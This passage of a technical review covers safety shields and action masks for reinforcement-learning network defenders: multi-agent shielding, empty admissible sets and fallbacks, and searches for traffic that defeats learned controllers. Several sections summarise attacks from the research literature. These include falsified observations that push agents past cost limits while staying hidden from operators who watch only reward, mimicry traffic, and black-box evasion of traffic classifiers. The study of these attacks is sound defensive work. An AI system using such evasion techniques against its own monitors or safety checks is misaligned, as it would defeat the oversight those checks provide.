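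Solving a safety game removes the fixed horizon, but both methods need a model of how the network will respond. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) argue that designers rarely know these dynamics. Their shield uses a set of possible transition probabilities instead of a single estimate, and they can learn this set from samples. They prove that the shield permits exactly the policies that are safe for every possibility in the set.

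This kind of caution makes the check more restrictive. If the designer in the example knew only that new connections take up between 5 and 15 places per step, the check would have to assume 15 and could permit only two drops instead of four.

Samples of ordinary traffic don't show what an attacker might do, so another option is to assume a hostile opponent. Pranger and Könighofer tested this in a grid game in which an adversary chased the agent. A shield computed for the worst case kept the agent away from the adversary, while an unshielded agent never learned to avoid it. The guarantee still depends on correct assumptions about the limits of what the adversary can do.

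### Switches that pass separate checks

Suppose an SDN controller can process 100 requests per interval and 60 are already arriving. Four switches are each about to install rules that would add 12 more. A check that evaluates each switch separately calculates a total of 72, so it passes all four. Together they bring the total to 108, which exceeds the controller's capacity.

The safety filter that Jamshidi and colleagues describe also checks each switch's proposed action separately, so it can permit actions that together overload the SDN controller. Limiting how fast the controller installs rules can prevent this, but some rules then take effect late. Silva's five agents could exceed a shared budget for the same reason, since their actions are checked separately.

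Each switch could instead count the other three as acting. The total would then be $60+12+36=108$ requests, so none of the four could act. This is safe but stricter than necessary, because any three could have acted together and brought the total to only 96.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the problem to two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where only the pair (1,1) is unsafe. If each agent's choice must be safe whatever the other does, both must always choose 0. The team can then never use (1,0), even if that pair earns the highest reward.

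#### Checking the combination

A central shield can check all the proposals together and permit every safe combination. For a single shared capacity limit, it only has to add up the requests. If it must also check how each combination affects later states, the work grows quickly with the number of switches. With six actions per switch, four switches have 1,296 combinations and twenty have about $3.7\times10^{15}$.

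The first shields for multi-agent reinforcement learning had this limit. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) trained agents to cross grid maps without colliding. Their central shield prevented every collision and changed the actions of as few agents as possible, but the researchers couldn't compute one for more than two agents on these maps.

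They then divided each map into blocks and gave each block its own shield. On two open-field tasks with four agents, unshielded agents collided 207 and 14,419 times during training, while agents with the smaller shields never collided. However, an agent crossing between blocks needs approval from both shields. On one of the grid maps, the average reward was 38 with the smaller shields and 74 with the central one. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes agents losing time near these borders while they wait for the shields to coordinate, and proposes shields that change as the agents move.

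A joint check requires every switch to send its proposed action for checking and wait for an answer. If the SDN controller does the checking, the wait is longest when the controller is overloaded. The check also needs a rule for choosing which switch to refuse. In the example, refusing the wrong one could leave the main source of the attack untouched.

#### Dividing the capacity in advance

The SDN controller can avoid most of this waiting by giving each agent a share of the capacity before it acts. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvelopeTC*, did this for agents that manage traffic on shared links. For a link of capacity $C$, the SDN controller keeps a fraction $\epsilon$ in reserve and guarantees each agent $i$ a minimum rate $m_i$. It divides the rest according to weights $\phi_i$:

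$$H=(1-\epsilon)\,C-\sum_j m_j,\qquad r_{\max,i}=m_i+H\,\frac{\phi_i}{\sum_j\phi_j}$$

Further caps depend on an agent's demand and its customer's contract. For example, on a 100 Mbit/s link with a 10 per cent reserve, four agents with equal weights and a guaranteed minimum of 10 Mbit/s could each use up to 22.5 Mbit/s, for a total of at most 90 Mbit/s. The guaranteed minimum also partly protects legitimate users from an overly strict rate limit, provided the attack traffic doesn't share their allocation.

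Fixed shares work badly for actions that an agent can't scale down. In the example with four switches, an equal split of the 40 spare requests gives each switch 10, so none of them can install rules that need 12 requests.

Bounds on each agent also don't stop agents from working against each other. Two agents may move traffic away from the same busy link, overload the alternative, and then both move it back. Jia and colleagues observed this in a network emulated on 1,024 cloud machines, where agents sharing a bottleneck reversed their routes 4.3 times per second. The rate fell to 0.4 when the SDN controller settled conflicts between them. These agents learned with decision trees instead of reinforcement learning, and the tests did not include attacks.

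Jia and colleagues prove that every action stays within the agent's bounds, but they caution that this does not guarantee the safety of the whole network. Measurements can be outdated, and a reroute within bounds can still move congestion to another link.

#### Promises between agents

Adalat and colleagues recover safe combinations without communication between agents while they are running. They assign each agent a condition to meet and call the full set of conditions a contract. Before training, a program checks that meeting all the conditions ensures the team's safety rule holds, and that the agents can always meet them. Each agent's mask then enforces its own condition and permits any action that is safe as long as the others meet theirs. If one switch in the example is required to install nothing, the other three can each add their 12 requests.

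The method was tested on six simulated tasks, none of which involved a computer network. In one task, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. If the runner's mask has to allow for the other two walking away at any time, it must keep the runner out of the doorways altogether. If the two agents commit to staying on the plates until the runner reaches the goal, the mask no longer has to do this. In three of the six tasks, masks based on worst-case assumptions about other agents could not satisfy the safety rule.

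The program must search for suitable promises. In the largest tasks, it examined up to 12,001 contracts and certified at most 390. The guarantee assumes an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, and each agent must be able to work out its current mask from what it observes. Agents can change contracts only between episodes, so a promise to install nothing would keep a switch idle for a whole episode unless the promise specified when the switch could take its turn.

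Switches have serious difficulty working out the current mask because they see only their own counters. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses agents with such limited views. Its shields could make agents safer than unshielded ones without reducing their performance, but this is a weaker result than the guarantee a certified contract provides.

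### Empty admissible sets and harmful fallbacks

Two sensible rules can together block every action. One rule might block RATE_LIMIT, DROP_FLOW and QUARANTINE when the SDN controller is overloaded. Another might forbid forwarding a known attacker's traffic in full, which rules out ALLOW, ALERT and MIRROR. If a known attacker's flood overloads the controller, both rules apply and the admissible set is empty.

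When the mask blocks all six actions, the formula for the masked policy divides by zero, because the admissible actions have a total weight of zero. If the program sets the scores of blocked actions to minus infinity, the calculation fails. If it uses a very large negative number instead, all six actions get the same score, so each has a probability of one in six. The agent then picks at random from forbidden actions, and no error alerts the operator. A safety filter that looks for the nearest admissible action cannot find one.

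Standard theory mostly avoids this problem by assuming that at least one policy satisfies all the constraints, which Kushwaha and colleagues state as the usual assumption for a CMDP. Checking that assumption is harder with several agents. In Adalat and colleagues' simulated warehouse, one robot can block another that is carrying a shelf, and the two have to make compatible moves at the same time. The blocking robot has no move that is safe against everything the carrier might do, so its mask can rule out every action even though the two could move safely by coordinating.

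A designer can rank the rules and relax the least important first. This guarantees that the agent can act, but it assumes that someone can decide beforehand whether overloading the SDN controller is worse than letting an attack through. The answer may differ between an office network and a factory.

The other option is a fixed fallback, which can also do harm. Suppose the fallback is to keep all existing rules and refuse new connections until the overload passes. This puts almost no load on the SDN controller and doesn't disturb existing connections. But if a gateway for safety sensors restarts during the attack, it can't reconnect, and the operator loses the sensors' readings.

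A verified fallback comes with a proof of when it is safe to use. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a method that pairs a backup policy with a set of recoverable states, from which the policy can always keep the system safe. A filter permits an action only if it leads to another recoverable state. In a multi-agent version, only some agents have to switch to the backup at any one time.

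ElSayed-Aly and colleagues used a simpler fallback, in which an agent stays where it is. Standing still can be unsafe, because another agent might be about to move into the same square. Their shields account for this in advance by keeping other agents out of the square until the first agent has left it. A network designer would likewise have to show that keeping the current rules is safe given everything the other switches may do.

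The fallback also has to be available during an overload. It could be, for example, a rate limit already stored on the switch. In EnvelopeTC, agents that lose contact with the SDN controller keep adjusting rates and queues within their last valid bounds, but start no new reroutes after half a second. This assumes that the old bounds still suit the traffic, which becomes less likely the longer the outage lasts.

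### Leaving an attack alone

The six-action defender probably always has at least one admissible action, because ALLOW requires no work from the SDN controller and so satisfies every limit on the controller's load. But this also means the agent can always choose not to respond to an attack.

The measures used to judge a defender can miss the resulting harm. Jamshidi and colleagues' disruption measure counts only harm from the defender's own actions, so a defender that always chose ALLOW would score zero disruption even if the attack cut off every user. Doing nothing also satisfied all three of Silva's budgets. A fuller measure would count every legitimate connection that failed, whether the attack or the defender caused the failure.

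Penalties for harmful actions can outweigh the reward that is supposed to discourage inaction. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues trained agents without a shield and raised the penalty for collisions step by step. On two of the four maps, the agents learned to stop trying to reach their targets, because that was the surest way to avoid a collision. A network defender with a heavy penalty for disconnecting users could similarly learn not to attempt containment.

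Safety specifications usually say only what must never happen. The rule "respond to every attack eventually" doesn't help, because an agent that waits can still respond later, so no single step ever breaks the rule. A deadline solves this problem. If $\mathsf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\mathsf{X}$ means "at the next step", a designer can require containment within two steps of an alarm:

$$\mathsf{G}\big(\text{alarm}\rightarrow(\text{contain}\lor\mathsf{X}\,\text{contain}\lor\mathsf{X}\mathsf{X}\,\text{contain})\big)$$

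A mask can enforce this rule with a short countdown. When the alarm sounds, all six actions remain available. If the agent has not contained the traffic after two steps, the mask blocks ALLOW, ALERT and MIRROR on the third step, leaving only the actions that limit, drop or redirect the traffic.

If the agent must act on every alarm, each false alarm causes a disruption. When detectors raise false alarms as often as those Mudgerikar and colleagues tested, a deadline for acting could do more harm than occasional inaction. The designer could require a milder response, such as a generous rate limit, until a second source confirms the attack.

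The deadline can also conflict with the limits on the SDN controller's load. If those limits block all three containment actions when the countdown ends, the admissible set is empty again. The designer therefore has to reserve capacity for the required response. In the example with 100 requests per interval, reserving 12 would keep one switch's response available. The reserve works only if ordinary requests can't use it, so the SDN controller needs a separate queue for defensive rules. Otherwise, a flood of new connections would use up the reserve before the deadline.

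## When the mask reads misleading observations

A mask depends on measurements of the network, so when those are wrong, a correct rule can still allow a harmful action or block a safe one. Suppose a rule blocks DROP_FLOW whenever the SDN controller's backlog exceeds 40. If the backlog is 60 but the mask reads 20, the agent may drop traffic and make the overload worse. The mask can also read 60 when the backlog is only 20, and then it blocks a drop that the controller could have handled.

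Readings can mislead in three ways, and each takes different powers to cause.

| Problem with the reading | Example | Can a traffic-only adversary cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate but ambiguous | An attack produces the same counts as a firmware update | Yes, by choosing what to send |
| Missing or out of date | The mask uses a backlog figure from before a flood began | Sometimes, by overloading the SDN controller or the links that carry the readings |
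| False | A compromised switch reports fewer PacketIn messages than it sent | No, this takes access to the switch, its counters or its messages |

The poisoning of BALLAST's digital twin relied on false readings, but an overload can make even accurate readings harder to interpret. Jamshidi and colleagues point out that when the SDN controller is saturated, new rules take effect late, so switches keep sending PacketIn messages for flows that should already have a rule. The PacketIn count then partly measures the overload.

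### Attacks that resemble ordinary traffic

The mimicry attacks that Jamshidi and colleagues tested imitate the burst of traffic from a firmware update while gradually raising the backlog.

One of the nine quantities their agents observe is the entropy of the traffic's sources, which measures how evenly the traffic is spread:

$$e=-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups of sources and $p_k$ is the share of traffic from group $k$. With eight groups, the entropy is 0.19 if one group sends 93 per cent of the traffic and the others send 1 per cent each. It is 1 if all eight send equal shares, which can happen during a firmware update or an attack, so even an exact reading doesn't distinguish the two.

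Jamshidi and colleagues combine entropy with the PacketIn rate, the number of recent rule changes, and the variety of ports and destinations. An attacker has to match all of these to go unnoticed. They also include harmless bursts in training, and agents lose reward for disrupting them. This protects real updates, but it may also teach the agents to tolerate an attack that looks like one.

Past frequencies don't solve the problem, because an attacker who imitates updates controls how often such bursts are attacks. A mask might block QUARANTINE because 19 of the last 20 bursts were updates, but that doesn't make the next one 95 per cent likely to be an update.

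A designer could instead use a traffic classifier and permit QUARANTINE only when it reports an attack. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to alter malicious traffic so that such classifiers miss it. The method succeeded more than 96.65 per cent of the time against six detection systems in 80 scenarios, without access to the systems' models or training data. One of the six had certified protection against earlier evasion attacks. The tests did not involve masks, but under the QUARANTINE rule, every attack the classifier missed would make that action unavailable. A rule that blocked ALLOW after an alarm would do less harm, because all six actions would stay available when the classifier missed an attack.

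Shields for physical systems have also relied on learned detectors. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) trained a detector to recognise states from which an agent would fail, and a backup policy to take over when it detected one. They tested 20 trained agents in simulations of robots, vehicles and an F-16 jet. Depending on the agent, the defence succeeded against 82.6 to 100 per cent of attacks. In the remaining cases, the detector could have missed the dangerous state or the backup policy could have failed to recover from it.

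### Permitting only what is safe in every possible state

A shield can also handle ambiguity without guessing. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, built shields that keep track of every state the system could be in, given all the actions and observations so far. The shield works as follows:

1. Start with every possible initial state.
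2. After each action, replace each state with all the states it could lead to.
3. Remove any state that doesn't fit the new observation.
4. Permit an action only if the agent can stay safe afterwards, whichever of the remaining states is the true one.

The designer has to know which state transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If the specification only lists states to avoid, the model can include transitions that never happen, but it must not omit any that do.

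In this invented example, a switch receives a burst of traffic that could be either a firmware update or an attack. Interrupting an update could leave devices unusable, so the shield forbids DROP_FLOW and QUARANTINE during an update. During an attack, the shield requires containment, so it forbids ALLOW, ALERT and MIRROR. RATE_LIMIT is the only action safe in both cases.

Suppose the burst could also be an emergency alarm from many safety sensors at once. Delaying those messages would be dangerous, so the shield forbids all three containment actions in that state. The table shows which actions remain allowed as the uncertainty grows. The last column shows the result if no shield rule requires containment.

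| States the shield can't rule out | Admissible actions | Admissible actions if containment is optional |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | RATE_LIMIT, DROP_FLOW, QUARANTINE | All six |
| Attack or update | RATE_LIMIT | ALLOW, ALERT, MIRROR, RATE_LIMIT |
| Attack, update or sensor alarm | None | ALLOW, ALERT, MIRROR |

When three states are possible, the shield either has no admissible action or permits only actions that forward the attack in full. An attacker whose traffic is consistent with all three states can therefore disable containment without falsifying anything.

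Even an action that is safe in each state separately may not be safe enough. If $B$ is the set of possible states, the shield permits

$$A_\varphi(B)=\{a:\text{the agent can stay safe from every set } B' \text{ that may follow}\}\subseteq\bigcap_{s\in B}A_\varphi(s)$$

For example, waiting one step might be safe during either an update or an attack, as long as the agent then allows the update or drops the attack. If the agent still can't tell them apart after that step, no action is safe in both cases, so the shield has to forbid waiting.

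Better information makes more actions admissible. In one task that Carr and colleagues used, an agent had to reach an exit while avoiding a faster robot. The agent could see only nearby squares, but it could scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point, the robot could have been in so many places that the shield blocked moves in two directions, and the agent scanned.

In a network, MIRROR could serve as the scan. The rules would have to let a possible attack continue while it ran, for instance by setting a deadline for containment. An authenticated schedule of firmware updates would also help, because the shield could rule out an update when none was due, although an attacker could still strike during a real update.

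Carr and colleagues tested their shields on six small grid tasks, none of which involved a computer network. On average, an unshielded agent broke the safety rules in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes and still broke them 1,023 times after training, while the shielded agent never broke them. Giving an agent the list of possible states without a shield did not make it safe.

Because such a cautious shield may block useful actions, the researchers also tried removing it during training. Agents had 5 violations after training when the shield was removed gradually, compared with 502 when it was removed suddenly. Like the soft masks described earlier, gradual removal does not guarantee safety.

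The shields took a few minutes at most to compute, but larger models could be much harder. A system with $n$ states has up to $2^n-1$ sets of possible states, which is more than a million for 20 states.

### Readings that arrive late

When a reading is delayed, the network could also be in any of several states, because it may have changed since the measurement. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, compute shields for this case. Their shield starts from the last known state and works out every state that could have resulted from the agent's chosen actions and the environment's possible behavior since then. It permits an action only if it is safe in all of those states.

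Suppose the SDN controller's backlog must not exceed 60, traffic can raise it by up to 6 per step, and DROP_FLOW adds 12 (again, invented numbers). If the latest reading $d$ is $k$ steps old and the agent has added no other work since, the shield can permit the drop only if

$$d+6k+12\le 60$$

| Age of the reading, in steps | Highest reading that permits DROP_FLOW |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48 |
| 2 | 36 |
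| 5 | 18 |
| 8 | 0 |
| 9 or more | Never permitted |

Once the reading is nine steps old, the shield must block the drop even if the last report showed no backlog. Delays this long can occur in practice. In Jia and colleagues' EnvelopeTC system, each agent reads its switch's counters every 50 milliseconds but may apply new limits from the SDN controller up to 500 milliseconds, or ten readings, late.

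The six-action defender may have a similar problem. Jamshidi and colleagues write the admissible set as a function of the nine quantities a switch observes, but their rules also test the SDN controller's backlog, which is not one of the nine. The safety filter presumably gets this figure from the controller, and a flood could delay it when the filter needs it most.

If a program replaces a missing backlog reading with zero, the mask will treat an unreachable SDN controller as idle. It is safer to keep the last value and track how old it is.

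Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in a driving simulator with half-second steps and delays of up to three steps. With longer delays, the shields made the car brake earlier and intervened for longer, but they prevented collisions in every scenario tested. The computing time for the shield that protected pedestrians rose from 0.8 seconds with no delay to 119 seconds with a three-step delay. That shield occasionally reached states with no permitted action because its model only approximated positions and speeds.

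The driving results apply only partly to networks. Braking early usually only delays a car, but a network defender that holds back early lets an attack continue, so it may have no equally safe way to wait.

### False readings and policies at their limit

An attacker who can falsify readings doesn't need to make traffic look harmless. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) is an early account of what such an attacker can do to agents that learned to respect a cost limit. The attacker, $\nu$, replaces the true observation $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$, that differs from it by at most a small amount $\epsilon$. The system's real state doesn't change.

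Let $V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}$ be the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ acts on false observations, and let $V_r^{\pi\circ\nu}$ be the expected total reward. The study proposes two attackers, one that maximises cost (MC) and one that maximises reward (MR):

$$\nu_{\text{MC}}=\arg\max_\nu V_c^{\pi\circ\nu},\qquad \nu_{\text{MR}}=\arg\max_\nu V_r^{\pi\circ\nu}$$

An attacker can make an agent exceed its cost limit by raising its reward if the agent already has the best policy within that limit, because it can then get more reward only by exceeding the limit. The attack is hard to notice for an operator who monitors only the reward. The same trade-off appears in network security, where Silva's reward-only defender scored far higher than the constrained one but greatly exceeded the Restore budget.

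Liu and colleagues also prove that whenever breaking the limit would pay, the best policy uses the limit in full: $V_c^{\pi^*}=\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the limit. Suppose the limit is 50 Restores per episode and a policy averages 40. Another policy ignores the limit, averages 90 and scores higher. An agent that uses the second policy in one episode out of five averages

$$0.8\times40+0.2\times90=50$$

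This agent stays within the limit and scores higher than the policy that averages 40, so that policy can't have been the best. But an agent that averages exactly 50 has no margin, so if false readings cause even one extra Restore per episode on average, the agent breaks the limit.

How far the cost can rise depends on how sharply the policy reacts to its observations. If the attacker falsifies only the observation in state $s$, the expected cost from that state rises by at most

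$$2L\epsilon\,C_m\left(p_s+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where $L$ measures how fast the action probabilities change with the observation, $C_m$ is the highest cost of one step, $p_s$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state next, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Liu and colleagues conclude from the $p_s$ term that a policy should stay well away from unsafe states. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, that term contributes at most 1 per cent of the bound, so the policy's smoothness matters much more.

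A mask with a fixed threshold is not smooth. If it blocks DROP_FLOW and QUARANTINE when the backlog exceeds 40, changing the reading from 40 to 41 removes both actions. The bound therefore gives no protection near the threshold.

### Attacks on simulated robots

The simulated robots in the experiments were a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant". In the Run task, a robot earned reward for speed and incurred costs for exceeding a speed limit or crossing a boundary. In the Circle task, it earned reward for following a circle but had to stay within a region narrower than that circle. The agents trained with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier, without a mask.

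As a remedy, Liu and colleagues trained agents on observations that the maximum-cost attacker had falsified. They gradually increased the size of the changes so that the agents could still explore early in training. The table shows the average cost per episode, and its last column shows how much reward the robustly trained agent gave up when nobody was attacking.

| Robot and task | No attack | Maximum-cost attack | Maximum-reward attack | Maximum-cost attack after robust training | Maximum-reward attack after robust training | Reward given up |
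|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 0.2 | 184.0 | 184.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10% |
| Drone, Run | 0.0 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 3.0 | 13.5 | 24% |
| Ant, Run | 1.3 | 65.6 | 120.7 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 12% |
| Car, Circle | 1.3 | 38.6 | 89.2 | 1.4 | 9.0 | 40% |
| Drone, Circle | 4.6 | 24.1 | 20.0 | 0.9 | 11.2 | 56% |
| Ant, Circle | 4.5 | 67.4 | 80.6 | 1.9 | 9.0 | 35% |

Both attacks greatly increased the cost for ordinary agents. The maximum-reward attack also kept the reward at or above its normal level in four of the six tasks, but in the Circle task it cut the car's reward by 34 per cent and the drone's by 83 per cent, drops an operator would have noticed.

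Robust training helped in every task but considerably reduced reward. Training on random noise did not work as well, with the car in the Run task still having a cost of 183.8 under the maximum-cost attack.

In theory, an agent that stays within its cost limit under the worst possible maximum-cost attack will stay within it under any other attack of the same size. But in most tasks, the maximum-reward attack caused higher costs than the maximum-cost attack, even after robust training. The experiments therefore can't have used the worst possible maximum-cost attack, so the guarantee doesn't apply to these agents.

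### What later work changed

Later attacks exposed more weaknesses in this kind of training. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker that links its changes over time, so they can build up from step to step. It compared agents trained against the maximum-cost attacker with agents trained by its own method, also called TCRL, which estimates the worst possible cost without simulating a particular attacker. The table gives average costs on the paper's versions of the Run and Circle tasks.

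| Robot and task | Maximum-cost training, maximum-cost attack | Maximum-cost training, linked attack | TCRL, maximum-cost attack | TCRL, linked attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, Circle | 8.6 | 25.3 | 15.6 | 3.8 |
| Ball, Run | 4.6 | 29.3 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Car, Circle | 2.7 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Car, Run | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Each method protected best against the kind of attack it was designed for. The older training left the ball robot vulnerable to linked attacks, and TCRL did worse than the older training against the maximum-cost attack in all four tasks.

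TCRL's results against the linked attack may also be too favourable. That attacker tried to lower the agent's reward and raise its cost, but TCRL's reward rose under attack in every task, by far more than the cost did. The attacker would have scored better on its own objective by leaving the observations unchanged, so it was probably not the worst case.

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) extends the attacks to teams of agents. The attack chooses false observations for several agents together and accounts for the other agents' attempts to compensate. In one task with a simulated robotic hand, six agents trained with a common method had a cost of zero. When the attacker falsified three agents' observations, the cost rose to 21.4 and the reward rose slightly, from 618.7 to 626.6.

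They also prove an upper bound on the extra cost from a single falsified step, and this bound grows with the square of the number of compromised agents. The measured costs grew more slowly, from 8.3 with one compromised agent to 10.7 with two and 21.4 with three. Switches that share an SDN controller could have a similar weakness, since false readings at a few of them could together cause an overload.

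Both attacks, like the original ones, require detailed knowledge of the agents' neural networks. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) avoids this requirement by learning substitute models from recorded behaviour. The attacker still has to alter the observations, which a traffic-only adversary cannot do.

The same paper warns that an episode's total cost can hide a serious attack. An episode with 15 violations in 100 steps has a lower total than one with 30 in 1,000, but its violation rate is 15 per cent rather than 3 per cent. The warning also applies to the six-action defender, because a severe overload ends its episodes early.

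All these experiments attacked learned policies, not hard masks. A mask can stop a deceived policy only if the mask's own readings are accurate. If both rely on the same false backlog figure, the policy may choose DROP_FLOW and the mask will permit it. Designers can reduce this risk by giving the mask separate data sources. For instance, a budget on Restores can count the defender's own orders, which don't depend on network readings. The SDN controller can also compare the number of PacketIn messages it receives from a switch with the number the switch reports, allowing for messages lost in an overload. This comparison could expose a compromised switch, but it can't detect mimicry, because mimicry leaves the counts correct.

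## Searching for traffic that defeats a defender, and repairing its rules

The attacks on simulated robots targeted a known weak point, the observations. An operator preparing to deploy a masked defender usually doesn't know its weak points, so the first task is to find the traffic that defeats it.

### Why average scores hide rare failures

Suppose a tester runs a learned controller and several established ones on a busy link under the same conditions. The table shows how much traffic each delivers (the numbers are invented).

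| Conditions | How often they occur | Learned controller | Best alternative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 99.8% | 98% | 98% | 0 |
| Main link cut | 0.1% | 4% | 5% | 1 |
| Short bursts of packet loss | 0.1% | 35% | 90% | 55 |

The learned controller delivers 97.8 per cent on average. If it handled packet loss as well as the best alternative does, that average would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the failure is hard to see in the average. But an attacker who can cause packet loss at will can hold delivery at 35 per cent for as long as the attack lasts.

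A search for the lowest score would settle on the cut link, where no controller can do much. The last column shows the regret, which is large only when the controller does badly and something else does well. If $e$ is a sequence of network conditions, $J(\pi;e)$ is the total reward that controller $\pi$ can expect under them, and $\pi^*_e$ is the best policy in a reference set, the regret is

$$R(e)=J(\pi^*_e;e)-J(\pi;e)$$

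### How REGUARD finds a failure

*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) presents REGUARD, which searches for cases of high regret and then writes rules to reduce it. The paper tests REGUARD on three learned controllers. Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video, Sage sets how fast a sender transmits (congestion control), and Park assigns jobs to servers (load balancing). All three manage performance, not security, and the tests included no attacker. Sage ran in emulation and the other two in simulators.

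The search works as follows:

1. A search program, itself trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the network conditions one step at a time. For Sage it can vary bandwidth, packet loss and delay. For Park it sets the size and arrival time of each job. The operator can limit the search to realistic values.
2. The controller and the reference policies each run under these conditions in separate copies of the network, so they can't affect each other.
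3. The search program earns the difference between the best reference policy's score and the controller's, so it learns to create conditions with high regret.

Sage's reference policies are the conventional congestion controllers BBR, Cubic and NewReno. Park's are simple dispatch rules, such as sending each job to the server that would finish it soonest. For Pensieve, the reference is a program that tries every sequence of quality levels for the next few pieces of video, using the actual future bandwidth. A real controller doesn't have that information, so some of Pensieve's regret comes from the reference's access to it.

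The table shows the average gap under ordinary conditions, under the conditions that the best competing search found, and under REGUARD's.

| Controller | Ordinary conditions | Best competing search | REGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 1.7% | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Park | 0.3% | 7.1% | 43.5% |
| Pensieve (logarithmic scale) | 1.09 | 4.00 | 4.84 |

The paper's abstract gives a performance loss of 43–64 per cent for all three controllers, but the detailed results give percentages only for Sage and Park. Pensieve's gap is reported on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Converted from that scale, the gap under REGUARD's conditions was about 5,600 times its ordinary size.

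That figure is less alarming than it looks, because the link in the largest mismatch that Hè and colleagues describe carried only 0.001 Mbit/s. At that rate, one second of video would take five minutes to download at the lowest quality and 72 minutes at the highest, which Pensieve chose. The video is unwatchable either way, but the difference still counts as regret. A search for high regret can therefore also drift towards outages if a bad choice makes them worse, so the operator has to set limits that exclude such conditions.

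Searching for high regret still works better than searching for low reward. An earlier method that looks for conditions in which the controller scores badly found a gap of only 1.19 for Pensieve, barely above the ordinary 1.09, while choosing conditions at random found a gap of 4.00.

### Turning failures into rules

REGUARD next compares the controller's actions in each high-regret run with those of the successful reference policy. It labels risky states by the correction they need: back off, push harder, or leave the action unchanged. It then derives rules that identify these states using thresholds set at percentiles of the readings from ordinary traffic.

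Park's rules show what this looks like. Under ordinary workloads, Park sent 5.6 per cent of jobs to one slow server, Server 1. Under REGUARD's workloads it sent 76.3 per cent there, even though at least one fast server was idle at 98 per cent of the steps. One rule marks a decision as risky if all of these conditions hold:

- The incoming job is small.
- Server 1 has noticeably more work than the least busy server.
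- The load is uneven across the servers.
- Server 9, a fast one, would still be lightly loaded after taking the job.

Other rules then list the servers that Park may use. If Park's choice is not on the list, REGUARD substitutes the permitted server that Park scored highest. Pensieve's rules work similarly, with an upper and a lower limit on video quality. Sage's action is a continuous number, so REGUARD raises or lowers it by a fixed amount. All three sets of rules are safety filters, which leave the controller's action unchanged when no rule applies.

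Park's filter could face an empty admissible set. A decision can be risky when no other rule permits a server, and the published formula gives no action for that case.

In the first round, the rules removed 85.0 per cent of the gap for Pensieve, 80.0 per cent for Sage and 79.1 per cent for Park, on test conditions that REGUARD had not used to derive them. They also slightly improved performance under ordinary conditions, whereas retraining the controllers on difficult conditions often worsened it, and in one case multiplied Sage's ordinary gap by about 15. The rules worked less well on some failures that other search methods had found, removing only 22 per cent of the gap in one set for Pensieve and 36 per cent in one for Park.

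A stronger test is to repeat the search against the protected controller, because the search can then adapt to the rules. Hè and colleagues did this three times, each time adding the new failures to the data and deriving all the rules again.

| Controller | Unprotected | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Ordinary conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 63.8% | 15.3% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.7% |
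| Park | 33.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Pensieve (logarithmic scale) | 4.84 | 1.93 | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.09 |

The remaining gaps are small, although Park's is still about eight times its ordinary size. Checking the rules takes little time. Sage's decisions took 41 per cent of its 10-millisecond interval without the rules and about 50 per cent with them.

A network defender could use the same method, but an attacker could manipulate the method's thresholds just as it could manipulate a limit on the backlog.

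### What the theorem certifies

Let $\tilde e$ be the conditions that the search returns and $e^*$ the worst conditions that the operator's limits allow. Hè and colleagues prove that

$$R(\tilde e)\ge R(e^*)-\varepsilon-\delta(e^*)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is how far the search falls short of the best result it could have found, and $\delta(e^*)$ is how far the reference policy used in practice falls short of the best one in the reference set. If the search finds a regret of 60, with $\varepsilon$ at most 5 and $\delta(e^*)$ at most 10, the worst possible regret is at most 75.

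The result gives a firm lower bound on the worst-case regret, which is at least 60 if a reference policy beats the controller by 60 points under some conditions. The upper bound of 75 depends on the accuracy of the values for $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The proof assumes a value for $\varepsilon$, and Hè and colleagues state that it does not guarantee that a particular learning algorithm will achieve it. If the search misses a failure entirely, $\varepsilon$ is large, but the tester cannot tell. A gap of 3.8 per cent after three rounds is therefore only the worst that the search found, and worse failures may exist.

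The theorem also covers only the operator's limits and the chosen reference set. If BBR, Cubic and NewReno all fail as badly as Sage, the regret is zero, even if some other controller would have succeeded. The term $\delta$ doesn't account for this, because it compares policies within the set.

The reference set for a network defender should include doing nothing. A regret search with that reference would have flagged Silva's constrained defender, which scored lower than an idle one.

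### Learned and conventional controllers under attack

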